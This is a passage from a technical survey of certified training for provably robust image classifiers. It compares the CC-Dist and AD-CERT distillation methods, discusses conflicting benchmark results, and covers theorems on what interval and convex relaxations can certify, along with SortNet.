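The loss of 19.9 points comes from the last row. Melis and colleagues chose that network because it led to the highest certified accuracy, but the PGD network with 30 epochs is better on both measures. A loss of 22 to 25 points is therefore a fairer estimate. In the first row, the certified network withstands AutoAttack on 35.95% of the images, almost exactly as many as its reference. The only benefit gained there for the loss of 25.5 points is that the robustness can be proved.

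Missing proofs are only a small part of the problem at 8/255. For the AD-CERT network in the last row, AutoAttack fails on 36.69% of the images and the verifier proves 35.84% robust, so less than one percentage point is undecided. The restrictions that training imposes to make the network easy to verify also make it a weaker classifier.

Certified training does not always lower robustness under attack. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the AD-CERT network withstands AutoAttack on 94.64% of the images and the adversarially trained one on 93.83%. In their study of certified training for empirical robustness, De Palma and colleagues report that pure IBP training outperformed training with a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 at large radii. They also found that the IBP loss of PGD-trained networks falls as the radius grows, so strong adversarial training tightens the bounds to some extent by itself. They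 attribute this to local linearity, meaning that the network is almost linear near each image.

### Lowering the weight on the bound

Some of the drop in clean accuracy in published results came from giving the interval bounds too much weight. De Palma retrained networks with CC-IBP, a loss that averages the margin under attack with the IBP bound, and lowered the bound's weight α until certified accuracy began to fall. On TinyImageNet, reducing α from 0.01 to 0.003 gave 41.28% clean and 26.53% certified accuracy, compared with 38.71% and 26.18% for the best expressive loss in the original experiments. On ImageNet64, a tenfold reduction in α gave 25.94% and 13.69%, compared with 22.73% and 13.30% in the original experiments.

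This adjustment takes no extra computation in training, so it is the obvious one to try first.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In CC-Dist and AD-CERT, the two have the same architecture, whereas distillation usually transfers the abilities of a large network to a small one. The teacher is adversarially trained, accurate and robust, but a verifier can prove almost none of that robustness. The student learns from the teacher's responses, while interval bounds in the student's loss keep it verifiable.

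In CC-Dist, the student imitates the teacher's features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer, while in AD-CERT it imitates the teacher's class probabilities.

### CC-Dist

Let tᵢ be the teacher's value for feature i at the unperturbed image, and let hᵢ be the student's value at the attack point. IBP provides a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ on the student's feature over the box. De Palma moves both bounds towards the value under attack:

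lᵢ(α) = (1 − α)hᵢ + αlᵢ and uᵢ(α) = (1 − α)hᵢ + αuᵢ.

The distillation term adds up, over all features, the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of this shortened interval:

R(α) = Σᵢ max{(lᵢ(α) − tᵢ)², (uᵢ(α) − tᵢ)²}.

The complete loss is the CC-IBP loss plus βR(α), with the same α in both parts. De Palma sets β to 5 divided by the number of features.

Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value under attack is 0.8, and the IBP interval runs from 0.2 to 1.6. At α = 0, the term uses only the value under attack and is 0.04. At α = 1, it is 0.64, because the lower bound of 0.2 is farthest from the teacher's value. At α = 0.01, a typical weight for 2/255, the interval shrinks to between 0.794 and 0.808, and the term is 0.042.

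The term rises continuously with α from the distance under attack to an upper bound on the worst distance in the box, so it has the same structure as an expressive loss. De Palma also proves that the margins in CC-IBP depend on the images only through the shortened intervals, because the last layer is linear. Both parts of the loss therefore act on the same quantities.

De Palma repeated each experiment six times. The table gives the averages with their 95% confidence intervals.

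| Dataset and radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 ± 0.29% | 81.59 ± 0.15% | 63.51 ± 0.25% | 64.43 ± 0.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 ± 0.32% | 55.18 ± 0.25% | 34.89 ± 0.39% | 35.05 ± 0.50% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 ± 0.40% | 43.86 ± 0.21% | 26.45 ± 0.24% | 27.61 ± 0.21% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 ± 0.95% | 28.62 ± 0.94% | 13.56 ± 0.15% | 14.12 ± 0.19% |

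Distillation raises clean accuracy in every row and clearly raises certified accuracy in all but the second. This is unusual, since most changes to a training loss improve one at the expense of the other. Distillation closes about 43% of the gap to the teacher's clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, 21% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 16% on ImageNet64, but only 4% at 8/255, where the gap is widest.

Distillation also works with other losses. Adding it to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R raised clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. De Palma found no significant benefit for SABR or MTL-IBP at 8/255.

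The teacher has to be robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with an ordinarily trained teacher, clean accuracy stayed at 81.48%, but certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below that of CC-IBP without a teacher. The exact form of the distillation term matters less. Matching the teacher's features only at the unperturbed image gave 81.52% clean and 64.50% certified accuracy, nearly the same as the full method.

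A more accurate teacher does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried an 18-layer residual network as the teacher, which reached 50.90% clean accuracy, compared with 47.18% for the CNN-7 teacher. Its student did worse on both measures, although the larger teacher had trained for only 30 epochs instead of 100.

The extra computation is small on CIFAR-10, where the teacher trains in about 37 minutes and the student in about four and a half hours. On TinyImageNet, the teacher needs a longer schedule, and total training time rises by almost 70%. Verification takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as it does for the CC-IBP networks.

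### AD-CERT

AD-CERT has a simpler loss. Let P be the teacher's class probabilities at the unperturbed image and Q the student's probabilities at the attack point. The loss is

(1 − α) · Σⱼ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ/Qⱼ) + α · L_IBP,

where L_IBP is the usual certified loss from interval bounds. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The formula is that of MTL-IBP with the attack loss replaced by the divergence.

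Melis and colleagues show that the new term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. The gradient with respect to the score for class j is Qⱼ − Pⱼ, the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's. Training therefore raises the student's score for a class when its probability is below the teacher's and lowers the score when it is above.

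This gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to the true class and 10% to the only other class, the divergence is smallest at a margin of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The ordinary attack loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother, but they do not test this explanation separately.

The divergence is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the strict definition of an expressive loss. In practice, α works much as it does in expressive losses. On TinyImageNet, lowering α raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

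The choice of images for distillation affects robustness. In a CIFAR-10 test at 2/255 without the IBP term, a student that matched the teacher only on unperturbed images reached 89.89% clean accuracy but only 30.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. When the student saw attacked images and the teacher saw clean ones, as in AD-CERT, clean accuracy was 88.64% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.62%. CC-Dist does not need attacked images in its distillation term because its CC-IBP loss already includes an attack.

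AD-CERT mainly raises certified accuracy. With the IBP term, its certified accuracy reached 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds only at 8/255, where AD-CERT averaged 53.76% clean and 35.78% certified accuracy, and MTL-IBP averaged 53.54% and 35.05%. The 0.22-point difference in clean accuracy is smaller than the variation between seeds.

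### Conflicting results for CC-Dist

Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist themselves, using the same teachers, settings and verifier as for AD-CERT. The table compares the results with those of De Palma's best-known networks, listing clean / certified accuracy for each.

| Dataset and radius | CC-Dist (De Palma) | CC-Dist (Melis and colleagues) | AD-CERT, same settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55% / 64.60% | 81.04% / 59.80% | 79.21% / 65.20% |
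| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.13% / 35.52% | 54.32% / 34.55% | 53.49% / 35.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.78% / 27.88% | 43.79% / 23.57% | 41.38% / 27.68% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two results for CC-Dist differ by almost five points in certified accuracy. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since De Palma's six runs averaged 64.43% with a narrow confidence interval. The two networks have similar clean accuracy and withstand AutoAttack about equally often (70.71% and 69.97%), so the main difference is that the one trained by Melis and colleagues is harder to verify.

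Both groups used the same α and the same l1 regularisation, and Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference. But when they tried four teachers at 8/255, the certified accuracy of CC-Dist varied only from 33.75% to 34.81%. The programs also differ in batch normalisation, where De Palma's takes the statistics for the training loss from the attacked images and the other uses the method of *CTBENCH*. Neither paper isolates the cause.

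The comparison favours AD-CERT because it uses the settings chosen for AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, one setting was an earlier, untuned value. De Palma's own test had the opposite result. Matching the teacher's outputs gave 80.61% clean and 63.65% certified accuracy at 2/255, which was worse than matching features. However, his version compared the teacher with a mixture of attacked outputs and interval bounds, so it was not AD-CERT. Until someone outside both groups repeats the comparison, the safest reading is that CC-Dist preserves more clean accuracy and AD-CERT may certify slightly more images.

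Melis and colleagues claim the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network on all five benchmarks, but most of their baselines come from the *CTBENCH* study by Mao and colleagues. In the same month, Kaulen and colleagues reported that earlier studies had often tuned the older methods used as baselines poorly. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the SABR and MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues retuned dominate the *CTBENCH* results, so part of AD-CERT's lead there may come from poorly tuned baselines.

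Tuning can also recover clean accuracy without a teacher. Kaulen and colleagues note that the *CTBENCH* settings often favoured certified accuracy, which markedly lowered clean accuracy on some benchmarks. Neither distillation paper tests whether a teacher still helps a network tuned as thoroughly as those of Kaulen and colleagues.

### What interval bounds can represent

Better training can reduce the drop in clean accuracy only if there are networks that are both accurate and provably robust under a relaxed certifier. In 2020, Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that such networks exist in principle. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box in the region lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

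IBP could therefore certify any finite set of labelled images if the boxes around images of different classes do not touch. For each class, there is a continuous score that is 1 on the boxes of that class and 0 on all other boxes. If a network approximates these scores with δ below 0.5, IBP proves that it classifies every box correctly.

The construction is easiest to see with a single input. It divides the range of f into thin horizontal slices. For each slice, it builds a step function that is 1 where f lies above the slice and 0 where f lies below it. The sum of these step functions, each multiplied by the thickness of its slice, approximates f.

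The step functions have to be easy for IBP. For every grid interval [p, q] on which f lies above the slice, the network therefore contains a plateau,

ReLU(1 − k·ReLU(p − x) − k·ReLU(x − q)),

which is 1 on [p, q] and falls to zero just outside if k is large. If the input interval lies inside [p, q], both inner ReLUs are zero throughout, so IBP obtains exactly 1. The network adds up the plateaus and caps the sum at 1. It needs plateaus for long grid intervals as well as short ones, because on a long input interval the IBP lower bound of every short plateau would be zero. IBP is then uncertain only about the slices that f crosses within the input interval, and there the true value varies too.

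With many inputs, each plateau covers a box instead of an interval, and the number of possible boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even with only two grid values for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible boxes, a number with 1,466 digits. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the network or its weights. It does not show that gradient descent can find such a network or that the network would classify new images correctly.

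### Limits of interval analysis

Mirman, Baader and Vechev later proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three suitably chosen points, there is a valid robustness claim about these points that interval analysis cannot prove.

Let the points be −2, 0 and 2 on a line, with the middle one in a class of its own. For any radius r below 1, the intervals around them do not touch, so a robust classifier exists. A network can use the margin

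1 − ReLU(k(x − r)) − ReLU(k(−x − r)),

which should be positive around 0 and negative around the other two points. On the middle interval both ReLUs are zero, so IBP gives exactly 1. On the outer intervals, the IBP upper bound is 1 − k(2 − 2r), which is negative if k exceeds 1/(2 − 2r).

The weight k must therefore be greater than 1 for r = 0.5, greater than 5 for r = 0.9 and greater than 50 for r = 0.99. For each radius below 1 there is a network that works, as the approximation theorem guarantees. The negative result rules out a single network that works for all of these radii.

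Mirman and colleagues have a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any fixed radius below 1, they construct a set of points spaced 2 apart that no such network can classify with interval certificates, even though the boxes around the points are disjoint. The number of points grows in proportion to the inverse of the radius. Depth therefore affects what IBP can certify as well as what a network can compute.

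Exact bounds are harder to achieve than certificates. No ReLU network that computes |x| has exact IBP bounds on all intervals. The largest value of |x| is s on each of the intervals [−s, 0], [0, s] and [−s, s], so exact upper bounds would be equal on all three. An IBP upper bound is a sum of terms that cannot decrease when the interval grows, so the three bounds can be equal only if every term is equal too. Traced back through the layers, this requirement means that the bounds on the input x must also be equal, but they differ between the intervals.

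### Tighter relaxations

The triangle relaxation gives an exact upper bound of 1 for |x| on [−1, 1]. The function equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the relaxation bounds these terms above by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which sum to 1.

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) compared which functions ReLU networks can represent with exact bounds under different relaxations. For functions of one variable, tighter relaxations give exact bounds for a larger class of functions, and sometimes for exponentially more networks representing the same function. With several inputs, some simple functions that are convex, increasing and piecewise linear have no network with exact bounds, even under the triangle relaxation.

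The maximum of two numbers, x and y, is an example. It equals y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs range over [0, 1], the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to reach (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound is the largest value of (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Writing the function differently doesn't solve the problem, because no ReLU network for it has exact triangle bounds on every box.

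A multi-neuron relaxation, which treats the ReLU jointly with x and y, gives the correct value of 1. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that such relaxations remain inexact on some networks, even if they describe a fixed number of units and layers as tightly as a convex set can. Unlike with the triangle relaxation, rewriting the network can help. Adding a polynomial number of ReLUs without changing the function can make the multi-neuron bounds exact.

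All these negative results concern exact bounds, but a certificate needs only a positive bound. The approximation theorem also covers the triangle relaxation, because it can certify whatever IBP certifies. Branch and bound, which supplies many of the certificates at small radii, is not subject to these limits because it splits the problem. The theorems therefore do not prove that the measured loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable, but they suggest why it is hard to avoid with networks of practical size: tight bounds can require many more units or very large weights.

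### SortNet and generated training data

SortNet, a network without ReLUs that Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 among the methods that De Palma compares. It limits how fast its outputs can change as its input changes. Each unit adds a trainable offset to every input, takes the absolute values, sorts them by size and returns a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

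If no input to such a unit changes by more than ε, its output changes by at most ε. The same bound then holds for every layer and for the final scores. A margin can therefore fall by at most 2ε, so the network is provably robust whenever the margin at the unperturbed image exceeds 2ε. Certification takes one ordinary forward pass and no relaxation.

The next table compares SortNet with CC-Dist, again as clean / certified accuracy.

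| Dataset and radius | SortNet | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% / 56.94% | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% / 40.39% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% / 18.18% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.79% / 9.54% | 28.17% / 13.96% |

At 8/255, SortNet certifies almost five points more than CC-Dist at nearly the same clean accuracy, so the dataset does not explain the limit of about 35% to 36% for ReLU networks. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius, but none of the theorems above proves this.

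SortNet's certified accuracy is also close to the 41.62% of images on which De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7 withstands AutoAttack. But that CNN-7 classifies 78.16% of the unperturbed images correctly, 23 points more than SortNet. SortNet has nearly closed the gap in robust accuracy between provably robust and adversarially trained networks, but the gap in clean accuracy is as large as before. At the smaller radii, SortNet has lower clean and certified accuracy than CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues point out that networks like SortNet are not smooth and pass gradients through only a few of their connections, which may make them hard to train.

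More training data can also help. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added images generated by a diffusion model to the training set. This raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by 1.39 points, to 41.78%. They also found that extra data affects certified and adversarial training differently, so gains reported for one do not carry over directly to the other. De Palma hopes that a robust teacher could also improve networks such as SortNet, but leaves this to future work.
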